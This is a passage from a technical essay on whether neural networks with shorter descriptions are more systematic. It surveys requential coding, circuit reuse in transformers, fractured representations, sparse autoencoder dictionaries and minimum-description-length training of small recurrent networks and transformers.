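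Requential coding gives much lower figures and a similar trend. Qiu and colleagues measured around 1 bit per weight in compute-optimal training. For all but the smallest networks, bits per weight fell as a power law in the number of weights, for both images and web text.

If the bits per weight fall as N^(−a), the total scales as N^(1−a) and shrinks only if a is greater than one. For example, if a tenfold increase in weights and data reduces the bits per weight from 1 to 0.8, going from 100 million to a billion weights lengthens the description from 100 million to 800 million bits. Over the same range, the number of training tokens rises from 2 billion to 20 billion, so the description shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04 bits per token. Qiu and colleagues find that the total grows, but more slowly than the number of weights.

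A larger network can therefore be simpler at equal loss and still hold more once its training is complete. The invented code lengths below show how:

| Loss | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 60 million bits | 30 million bits |
| 3.2 | 100 million bits (end of training) | 60 million bits |
| 2.9 | Not reached | 200 million bits (end of training) |

At each loss in the table that both networks reach, the large network has the shorter description. But when training ends, its description is twice as long as the small network's. The extra bits encode what it learned in reaching a lower loss than the small network ever did.

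If a systematic network is one with a short description, the larger networks in these experiments were more systematic when compared at equal loss, subject to the doubts about computation and upper bounds, but less systematic when compared at the end of training. The end-of-training result also fits the idealized learner in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, which accepts a longer model when there is enough data for the model to save more bits in encoding the data than it adds in its own description.

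A third option is to count bits per training token, since a description that shrinks relative to the data seems to cover more cases with each rule. This ratio matters for prediction. Qiu and colleagues use it to calculate a guaranteed limit on how much worse a network does on new text than on its training text. For a network with 247 million weights and compute-optimal training on characters, the limit was 0.26 nats per character.

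The ratio of description length to training data can fall even when a learner has learned no rules. A learner that memorizes the table of 10,000 sums stores at most 76,400 bits. That is at most 0.76 bits per example after practising on 100,000 randomly chosen sums, and 0.076 after a million. The ratio falls only because the same sums repeat. Real text also repeats names, facts and phrases, so the number of bits per token can fall even if a model stores each of them separately.

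### Forgotten information and different mechanisms

To measure an existing model with a requential code, a researcher first has to distil it into a new network. The code describes this new network, the student, which is only an approximate copy of the original model, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so it may produce them by a different mechanism. If the teacher stores an addition table, a student trained on its answers might learn to add, and the student's short code would not describe how the teacher stored the sums.

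The code also never gets shorter during training, even when the student forgets something. Qiu and colleagues saw the code keep growing when they trained a network repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The guarantee about new text was best after about one pass through the data, then worsened as the network memorized more.

Forgetting matters especially when a network replaces separate cases with a rule, as Freeborn's network for addition modulo 113 did. There were about 7,660 training sums, and each answer takes 6.8 bits, so a table of the answers takes about 52,000 bits. If a student memorized the answers and then replaced them with a rule, its requential code would include the bits for both, so the code would get longer as the student became more systematic.

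Alice might avoid some of this extra code length by using a teacher that already knows the rule. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to remove forgotten information from the code in the general case. Until someone finds a way, detecting that a network has switched from storing cases to using a rule requires looking at its internal mechanisms.

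## Shared features and circuits inside networks

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out a task. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. If two tasks use the same circuit, the network reuses its parts, as a systematic system should. This should also shorten the network's description, because a shared part has to be described only once.

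### Why reuse saves bits

Suppose that k tasks each need a part that takes c bits to describe. Separate copies take kc bits. A single shared part takes c bits, plus a reference of r bits in each task to say which part to use, so the total is

c + kr.

A reference to one of 1,024 parts takes 10 bits. If 20 tasks need the same 400-bit addition routine, separate copies take 8,000 bits, while one shared copy and 20 references take 600.

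Sharing doesn't pay for very small parts. Twenty copies of an 8-bit part take 160 bits, but one copy with 20 references takes 208.

Sharing a part can also fail to shorten the description when the tasks need different versions of it. Suppose the shared part suits one task exactly and each of the others needs e bits of exceptions. The total length is then c + kr + (k − 1)e bits.

| 20 tasks, 400-bit part | Total bits |
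|---|---|
| Separate copies | 8,000 |
| Shared, no exceptions | 600 |
| Shared, 100 bits of exceptions per task | 2,500 |
| Shared, 390 bits of exceptions per task | 8,010 |

Using one shared description for similar parts of a network saves little or nothing when listing the exceptions takes almost as many bits as describing another part in full. The shortest description of a network may therefore describe several similar parts separately, so finding near-duplicates doesn't prove that a network is unsystematic.

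Ordinary training lowers the loss without penalizing the extra bits needed to describe a second copy of a routine. A network with two copies can predict as well as a network with one, so whether trained networks share their parts is an empirical question.

### Names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 384 attention heads. The first was the name task that Gupta and colleagues later used, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. In the second, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

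Merullo and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing a head's output with its output on a different input and measuring how the answer changed. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, such as a name or "pencil", and mover heads at the end of the circuit copy a word from the text into the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the heads between these two groups. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, other heads steer them towards the right object.

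Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two. Not all circuits overlap this much. The name circuit in a smaller GPT-2 model, for example, shares essentially no heads with a circuit for comparing numbers.

The model always got the name task right but was right on the colour task only 49.6% of the time, though it always answered with one of the three colours on the table. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the name circuit.

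This repair is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, because the researchers used what they knew about one circuit to fix the other. But it also means GPT-2 Medium had a suitable part and often didn't use it.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found that a model used some of the same attention heads for artificial and natural text. They used prompts made of repeated symbols to choose eight heads in a Pythia model with 410 million weights. They then disabled those heads while the model judged whether more reports supported one state of affairs or another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they disabled random heads from the same layers. However, both tasks had yes-or-no answers, so the heads may help to produce such answers rather than to weigh evidence.

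### Overlap between unrelated tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) cite a 2025 study by Philipp Mondorf and colleagues as further evidence of reuse. Mondorf and colleagues studied circuits for editing strings of symbols. Operations with similar functions had overlapping circuits, and the researchers could combine these circuits to represent more complex operations. But Li and Subramani object that overlap alone doesn't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs.

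They tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and two sets of school science questions, using five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each component affected the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components they kept in at least half of its examples. They then disabled each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on all six tasks, using 200 new examples of each.

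They did this first with whole attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model), and then with individual MLP neurons (at least 229,376 per model). The table shows results for two methods of estimating a component's effect.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

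When circuits were made of whole components, disabling the circuit for one task damaged the other tasks almost as much as the task itself. Under the first method, the circuits for two tasks shared an average of 56% of the components that appeared in either one. The circuits that the two methods found for a single task overlapped by only 23%, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

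Overlap between whole components can be misleading because each MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Suppose a block has 10,000 neurons, and one task uses 100 of them while another uses a different 100. A researcher who counts blocks would find complete overlap, even though the tasks share no neurons. Sharing the block doesn't shorten the description, which still has to cover all 200 neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, which is not very informative about any particular task.

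Merullo and colleagues found 78% overlap, which is higher than the 56% average here when measured the same way. But the two studies used different models and methods, and Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads. Their repair experiment doesn't depend on how much overlap is normal.

The neuron results don't rule out shared rules either. Few neurons recurred even between examples of the same task, so a rule may be spread over many neurons, with different ones standing out in each example. Li and Subramani also tried features that a sparse autoencoder found in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature is a pattern of activity that stands for some property of the input. Feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

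They also followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, through its training. The consistency of its circuits across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. By this measure, longer training didn't make the model use more of the same parts for related cases.

### Changing a fact once

If a network stores a fact in one place and uses it everywhere, changing it there should change every answer that depends on it. For example, a researcher might edit a network's fact about who a country's prime minister is, then ask which party the prime minister leads. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, compared methods for making such edits. One older method, ROME, inserts a new fact by changing the weights of an MLP layer.

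After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly gave 61.5% of the new facts when asked directly, but correctly answered only 12.5% of the multi-step questions that depended on them. Some of this gap is expected, because a multi-step question also requires other facts. But when Zhao and colleagues changed only the parts of GPT-2 Large that were active in multi-step reasoning, it answered 50.4% of such questions correctly, compared with 15.0% after ROME edits. The ROME edits therefore left unchanged something that multi-step answers use, which could be a second copy of the fact or a route to the answer that bypasses the edited weights.

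### Features shared across languages

Languages provide a test of reuse because the same facts and ideas appear in all of them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features for the same question in English, French and Chinese. When asked for the opposite of "small", it used shared features for smallness and for opposites, along with features specific to each language. It shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

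This is some of the most direct evidence that more capable models reuse more of their parts. However, the comparison covers only two models and counts features rather than bits. Also, features that respond to the same idea in two languages may feed into separate circuits.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested sharing in a more controlled way. They gave a model several copies of its 16,384-token vocabulary, so that each text could appear in any of several "languages" with identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. A network that recognized the copies as equivalent could learn everything once. A single subtraction in Python converts one copy into another, but a language model has a separate vector for every token, so it has to learn the correspondences one by one.

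The models mostly learned each copy separately. A model with 42 million weights needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight copies as with one. In a model with 15 million weights, two copies raised the final loss by 0.22 bits per token, and four raised it by 0.45. With about a billion weights, two copies still raised the loss by at least about 0.2 bits per token, so the larger model was no better at sharing between copies.

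When Howe and Wingate gave each token the same starting vector in every copy of the vocabulary, the model learned as fast as with a single vocabulary, even though the vectors were free to drift apart. A shared solution therefore existed, and gradient descent could keep it but didn't find one from an ordinary random start.

Some models were also trained on texts in one copy followed by the same text in another. They learned to translate almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.04 nats per token on the second half. For most numbers of copies, however, this hardly reduced the disadvantage of learning each copy separately. It did help with eight copies, but the billion-weight model improved only when at least half of its training data were translations. Evidently, a model can learn how two parts correspond without merging them.

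Real languages have names, numbers and some word fragments in common, which should make it easier for a model to share features between them. Howe and Wingate trained models with 87 to 620 million weights on English and Chinese Wikipedia, using either one tokenizer for both languages or completely separate vocabularies. The losses were close, and the gap shrank during training, which suggests that the models with a common tokenizer shared little between the languages. But the experiment was short, and they make no claim about larger models.

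Even within one language, different formats of the same facts can compete for space. Howe and Wingate trained models with 35 million weights on the details of 15,000 invented people. A model that saw only biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in them. When the same facts also appeared as questions and answers, accuracy on the biographies fell to 18.8%. Accuracy was higher, at 51.5%, when the two formats had separate vocabularies and the model couldn't share anything between them.

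The evidence from frontier models is mixed. Howe and Wingate cite 2025 work in which these models, answering without a reasoning step, consistently failed to recall facts in one language when Wikipedia contained them only in another. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because a model can use the same feature for a concept such as smallness across languages while storing a fact about a town in a form it can retrieve in only one language.

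### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposed the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which resembles Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for one concept, and entangled if those mechanisms interfere with things that should be independent. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce both. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent properties stay separate.

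Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture is drawn by a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Users chose the pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and combined the networks behind them to produce new pictures. Kumar and colleagues took a network that users had bred to draw a skull, gave its layers new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

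Since the inputs are positions, each neuron's activity over all inputs can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are mostly symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and only 24 of them are distinct. In the trained network, symmetry first appears in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the whole picture.

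The trained network might look disordered merely because its real features are combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined such combinations and moved the weights in random directions, and the contrast remained.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a simpler example with the function |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built a network by hand from the formula

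|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Later layers work only with the sum, so changing one weight there changes the slope on both sides, while a network that represents the sides separately needs two changes. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained both kinds of network to lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raise it again, using only positive values of x. After 20 rounds, the hand-built network was still much more accurate for negative x than networks that had learned the function by gradient descent.

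The hand-built network kept this advantage only when the slope changed in small steps, because a large jump could break the symmetry. It had no advantage when the new target was an unrelated sawtooth pattern. The data may also fit more than one unified rule. Between −1 and 1, for instance, |x| is identical to part of a repeating triangle wave. As with the two rules for adding binary numbers, the data alone don't determine which rule a systematic learner should adopt.

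Lehman and Stanley also added spare neurons to Picbreeder networks without changing their pictures. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot when trained on part of a picture. If extra capacity has the same effect in other networks, larger models could become more fractured, though they also train on much more varied data.

### How much of a trained network is duplication?

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues looked for duplicate neurons in picture-drawing networks. When two neurons in a layer had nearly the same activity pattern, they removed one and trained the rest further. In one network, repeating this cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343. At 16 bits per weight, plus the positions of the surviving weights, the description shrank from about 88,000 bits to 7,300. The remaining activity patterns were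 also more symmetrical.

They then changed each weight slightly and used an image-recognition model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the proportion of weights that passed this check.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing near-duplicates, best result | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Bred by Picbreeder users | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

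The pruned networks all had the same number of weights, so a code that uses a fixed number of bits per weight would give them the same length. Their scores still differed, so this kind of description length misses part of what makes a network orderly. But the score doesn't measure only reuse, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

The score peaked at a different depth for each picture, so adding layers didn't always improve it. Gradient descent can also find more orderly solutions when something besides the loss rewards them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, obtained more regular patterns by penalizing a network for activity that a small second network couldn't compress.

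### From pictures to large models

Kumar and colleagues use these small networks as an analogy for language models and look for signs of fracture in how language models behave. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed when the list contained words.

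These examples are weak evidence of duplicate mechanisms. GPT-3 might have had one addition routine that received a garbled count of geese. Both models are several generations old, and Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. This improvement is ambiguous, like GPT-3's progress with two-digit sums, because GPT-4 might just have handled more cases separately.

Studies of internal mechanisms are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It tracked the board, but with many local rules, including one for a particular move next to two particular occupied squares. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly with a rule for adding numbers near 40 to numbers near 50.

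A collection of such rules can still be compact. Suppose a network adds two numbers from 0 to 99 by combining a rough sum with an exact last digit. It divides each number's range into 20 groups of five, which makes 400 pairs of groups, and stores the smallest possible sum for each pair. Within a pair, the sum can take only nine consecutive values, so the last digit determines which one is right. The rough sums take about 2,100 bits and the table of last digits takes about 330. Together with a short rule for combining them, they are several times longer than the addition program but about thirty times shorter than the full table. The network uses each entry in the last-digit table for 100 different sums, so it is partly systematic even though it doesn't add the way people learn to at school.

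Each skull network draws one picture, so it can reuse symmetry only across the two halves of a single task, while a language model uses arithmetic in thousands of tasks and could benefit much more from sharing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might eventually learn that all skulls are symmetrical, but they didn't test this. They also acknowledge that other forms of gradient descent might produce less fracture.

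The hypothesis therefore has good support in small networks that learn a single picture. The vocabulary experiments support one part of it, that networks duplicate what they could share, in language models with up to about a billion weights. Whether the hypothesis holds for frontier models is still open, though Anthropic's comparison across languages suggests that at least some kinds of duplication decrease as models get larger.

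### Choosing features by description length

Researchers have to choose which features or components to count before they can measure reuse, and description length can guide the choice. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each activation by adding up a few of them. If A features are active, the dictionary has D entries, and the strength of each active feature takes B bits, then describing one activation takes about

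A × (B + log₂ D) bits.

For example, one dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. Listing the active features and their strengths, with 7 bits for each strength, takes about 1,400 bits per activation. Writing out the activation's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The dictionary itself takes about 134 million bits at that precision, so using it shortens the total description only after about 34,000 tokens. This comparison slightly favors the dictionary, because its features reproduce the activations only approximately.

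Researchers often train these autoencoders to use as few active features as possible, but this can reward memorization. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would be impossibly large, yet it would need only one active feature per text. Description length includes the about 2,000 bits needed to identify that feature, which sparsity doesn't measure.

Sparsity and description length can also differ on whether to reuse features. Suppose that "red" and "square" each apply to 10% of inputs, independently of each other. One dictionary contains just these two features, and another contains "red square", "red but not square" and "square but not red". The second is sparser, averaging 0.19 active features per input instead of 0.20. But recording which features are active takes 0.954 bits per input with the second dictionary and 0.938 with the first, so the two reusable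 features give the shorter description. If most red things were square, the second dictionary could take fewer bits. For example, it takes 0.60 bits per input when 9% of inputs are both red and square.

When researchers applied this criterion to handwritten digits, the shortest description used features that resembled long strokes, which several digits can share. Larger dictionaries of features contained nearly whole digits, and smaller ones contained fragments. The result depends on how common each combination of features is in the data, and it describes activations, not the computation that produces them.

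Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights. It splits them into components that add up to the original network, favouring splits in which each component is simple and any one input needs only a few. If a network has 1,000 components and an input needs 10, identifying those 10 takes about 78 bits. If components didn't have to be simple, the whole network could count as a single component that every input uses, and identifying it would take no bits. A component that many tasks need would be a natural unit for measuring reuse, because its description counts only once.

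### Turning overlap into bits

None of these circuit studies converts the overlap it found into bits saved. Each attention head in GPT-2 Medium has about 262,000 weights, or about 1 million bits at 4 bits per weight. The name and colour tasks together use 32 heads and share 25 of them. With separate heads they would need 57, so by a naive estimate, sharing seems to save about 26 million bits.

The same method gives absurd results for MLP blocks. The 14 blocks common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B contain about a billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, counting them once instead of six times would appear to save about 21 billion bits, more than the whole model takes. Yet the neurons that matter for different tasks hardly overlap. The conversion counts everything in a block as shared, including the parts that none of the tasks uses.

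A better measure would compare networks that perform equally well. If L(A) and L(B) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of networks that do one task each, and L(A, B) is the length for a network that does both, sharing saves

L(A) + L(B) − L(A, B).

For example, if the separate networks take 60 and 50 million bits and the joint network takes 80 million, sharing saves 30 million. A code for the training run could give upper bounds on all three lengths, but subtracting upper bounds is as unreliable here as it was for the loss curve.

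Howe and Wingate come closest to measuring reuse in bits, although they measure the data code rather than the model code. With two copies of the vocabulary, their model of 15 million weights needed an extra 0.22 bits per token, or about 220 million bits for a billion tokens of text. A network of the same size that shared its parts between the copies would have needed almost none of those extra bits.

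## Experiments that train networks towards short or long descriptions

Ordinary training penalizes a network only for poor predictions, so a network can store the same routine twice without increasing its loss. Some researchers have instead trained networks to minimize the whole two-part code, which adds the length of the network's description to the loss. If brevity leads to systematicity, these networks should learn the rule behind their data. Other researchers have kept the ordinary loss and varied the data, to test whether networks tend to learn shorter rules anyway.

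### Recurrent networks trained on a two-part code

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry some internal values forward to the next step. They scored the networks during training with the two-part code L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the network.

Their code for a network lists each unit's activation function (the formula that turns the unit's input into its output), any constant added to its input, and its outgoing connections. Each weight is a fraction. The code for a whole number is a row of 1s that gives the number's approximate length in binary, then a 0, then the number in binary, so 5 becomes 1110101. With its sign, the weight 2/5 takes 12 bits. Lan and colleagues also chose a code length for each activation function, from 0 bits for a linear function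 to 8 bits for a step function. These lengths are part of the description language, and other lengths could favour other networks.

Gradient descent can't minimize this score, because the length of a fraction's code jumps as the weight changes. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It started with 125,000 random networks and, for 25,000 generations, replaced networks that scored badly with altered copies of better ones. An alteration could add or remove a unit or connection, or change a weight.

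Most of the tasks used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. The network had to predict each symbol in a string from the ones before it. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. Dyck-1 contains strings of correctly matched brackets. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, so a network has to remember which kind was opened last as well as how many are open. In another task, the networks added binary numbers digit by digit.

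For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks by gradient descent. The table shows accuracy on unseen examples after training on the larger training set for each task.

| Task | Training examples | Trained on two-part code | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 500 | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 500 | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 500 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
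| aⁿb²ⁿ | 500 | 100% | 99.9% |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 500 | 100% | 98.9% |
| Dyck-1 | 500 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Dyck-2 | 20,000 | 99.3% | 89.0% |
| Binary addition | 400 | 100% | 79.4% |

For the first five languages, accuracy counts only the symbols that the rule determines. For the bracket languages, it is the share of steps at which the network gives almost no probability to any illegal symbol.

The training strings for aⁿbⁿ had at most 22 a's, while the test strings had up to about 1,000. A score of 99.8% on this test does not show that a network can predict where each string ends, because a network that predicted everything else correctly would get the same score.

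The networks trained on the two-part code were small enough to check by hand. The one for aⁿbⁿ has a single hidden unit, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. When the count returns to zero, the network predicts the end of the string. Lan and colleagues traced every unit's value through each phase of a string and proved that the probabilities are correct to within one in a million for every n. For aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, the search found a network with only one counter, though the task seems to need two. The network counts the a's and b's together, then counts back as the c's arrive.

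In the addition network, one unit adds the two current digits and the carry. Another unit halves this total and rounds down to get the new carry, and the output is the total minus twice the new carry. If both digits and the carry are 1, the total is 3, the new carry is 1 and the output is 1. The network trained only on numbers up to 20, but a proof by induction shows that it adds numbers of any length correctly. It is therefore systematic in the same way as the addition program, and its units compute the parts of the rule.

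The search didn't always find the network with the shortest code. For Dyck-2, Lan and colleagues built a correct network by hand, using a stack, which is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Its two-part code took 147,804 bits, 693 fewer than that of the best network the search found.

The researchers repeated the aⁿbⁿ experiment with other scores to separate the effect of the score from that of the search. Two of these scores used standard penalties on the weights. L1 adds up the weights' absolute values, and L2, which is closely related to weight decay, adds up their squares.

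| What the search minimized | Hidden units | Connections | Test loss, bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network length alone | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Data length alone | 126 | 299 | Infinite |
| Data length and L1 penalty | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Data length and L2 penalty | 6 | 33 | Infinite |
| Data length and network length | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

Minimizing network length alone produced a network that had learned nothing and assigned equal probability to the three symbols. The infinite losses came from networks that gave zero probability to a symbol that then occurred. Only minimizing the full two-part code led to the best possible loss.

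### Standard penalties and perfect networks

A fairer test of the standard penalties is whether a search that uses them keeps a perfect network when it starts from one. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) started from "golden" networks, whose predictions match the true probabilities, and ran a genetic search under each of four scores. The six tasks included nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a toy version of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

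Each cell below gives the final network's length in bits, then the percentage by which its test loss differed from the best possible.

| Task | Golden network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 / 0.1% | 460 / 0.2% | 600 / 11.4% | 430 / 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 / 0.0% | 366 / 0.1% | 602 / 3.2% | 736 / 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 / 0.1% | 753 / 7.5% | 1,140 / 10.7% | 353 / 15.1% |
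| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 / 2.0% | 1,629 / 16.1% | 2,248 / 21.3% | 1,757 / 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 / −0.4% | 1,268 / 1.0% | 1,200 / 1.4% | 3,004 / 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 / 2.0% | 1,215 / 12.6% | 1,330 / 21.0% | 2,625 / 39.4% |

MDL came closest to the best loss in every task. It also came closest when the search could change only the weights. In toy English, for instance, the excess loss in that case was 0.8% with MDL, 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2.

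But when there is too little data to justify the perfect network, MDL will replace it with a shorter one that is slightly wrong. For Dyck-2, the replacement was 252 bits shorter and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings. At that rate, the perfect network would give the shorter total description only after about 14,000 strings. For toy English, the chosen network gave zero probability to some symbols that could occur.

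Abudy and colleagues also trained golden networks by gradient descent on the three tasks where this was possible, and all of them drifted away from the perfect solution. Without a penalty, the excess loss rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, while with L1 or L2 it reached up to 5%. The codes for the weights became 20 to 35 times longer. Much of that extra length probably comes from digits that rounding could remove with little effect on the predictions. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) reports a similar failure for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, built by hand for aⁿbⁿ. The perfect network was an optimum under MDL but not under the standard penalties.

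Abudy and colleagues blame the L1 and L2 penalties for measuring the size of the weights, not the information in their digits. In their encoding, the weight 0.1 is written as 1/10 and takes 12 bits, while 0.02234 is written as 1117/50,000 and takes 57. L1 and L2 penalise the second weight less because it is smaller. In principle, a network could store its whole training text in the digits of one small weight.

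If weights have a fixed number of digits, networks can't exploit this loophole. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step δ. For a function f with a long shortest program, the smallest possible weight penalty is about

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. The penalties L1 and L2 correspond to p = 1 and p = 2. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, and most of the information lies in which weights are nonzero. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000, so each nonzero weight accounts for about 20 bits.

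Musat's theorem gives weight decay a much better justification than the experiments with formal languages suggest. But it describes only the best possible network under a well-chosen penalty strength, and Musat doesn't show that training finds that network. Abudy and colleagues used a single penalty strength in their gradient-descent experiments, and their weights could take far more values than in the theorem.

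### A short solution that gradient descent misses

Shaw and colleagues based their codes for transformers on the fact that a transformer can act as an interpreter, running a program stored in extra tokens before the input. The interpreter has a fixed length, so the description grows only with the program. They also designed a version whose length gradient descent can minimize. It uses a variational code, like the one for probes, with a mixture of Gaussians as the prior, so weights that cluster around a few shared values take few bits.

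Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, a task called parity. They trained on short sequences and tested on longer ones. They also set one transformer's weights by hand, translating them from a short program, and then trained it further.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for network | Bits for training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
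|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | Not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The network set by hand scores much better on the objective, but training from a random start with the standard optimizer ended with a description more than 3,000 times as long. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much simpler network that only had to copy its input, training again failed to find the short solution. The bell curves had merged into one, so clustering the weights no longer shortened the description.

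Parity may also be unusually hard for transformers because it has a short description in ordinary programming languages but not in terms of the operations transformers compute. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, measure description length in C-RASP, a formal language of counting operations that resembles what transformers compute. A leading hypothesis is that transformers can learn a task from short strings and extend it to long ones only if C-RASP can express the solution. C-RASP can't express parity for strings of every length, though one line of Python can.

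C-RASP can express parity for strings with at most k a's, but the formula's size grows as a power of k. The number of training strings required by the best known guarantee of success then grows exponentially with k. A formula that checks for more than k a's grows only as a power of log k, and the guarantee requires far fewer strings. In experiments by Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers extended this kind of counting to longer strings much better than they did parity.

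### What ordinary training prefers

Ordinary training often finds simple functions even when the loss has no term for the network's description length. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes evidence that networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. In some experiments, the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. Some ways of choosing the initial weights weaken this bias towards simple functions and make networks generalize worse.

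Such a preference is informative only if researchers define "simple" independently of what networks do. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor corresponds to some description-length function, so every predictor prefers what is simple in some language. The research it discusses avoids this circularity by measuring the simplicity of functions with Lempel-Ziv compression, a general method for shortening repetitive strings. The preference can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which transformers failed to learn from some noisy datasets because they preferred simpler functions.

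*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* turns the preference into a numerical prediction. As with the photographs of water birds, a network should switch from a simple feature to a more predictive one once there are enough examples to make up for the longer description. If the simple feature's model has length L₁ and leaves d₁ bits to encode per label, and the complex one's has length L₂ and leaves d₂ bits, the switch should come when the number of training examples is

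N = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂).

In the test with handwritten digits, the networks had to judge whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5, using its shape, its colour or a watermark at the edge of the picture. To estimate each feature's length, the researchers trained a network on pictures in which they had shuffled the other features, then measured the area between its loss curve and its final loss. They compared the predicted switch points with those of networks trained on the original pictures. To see which feature these networks relied on, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time in the test pictures and recorded how far accuracy fell.

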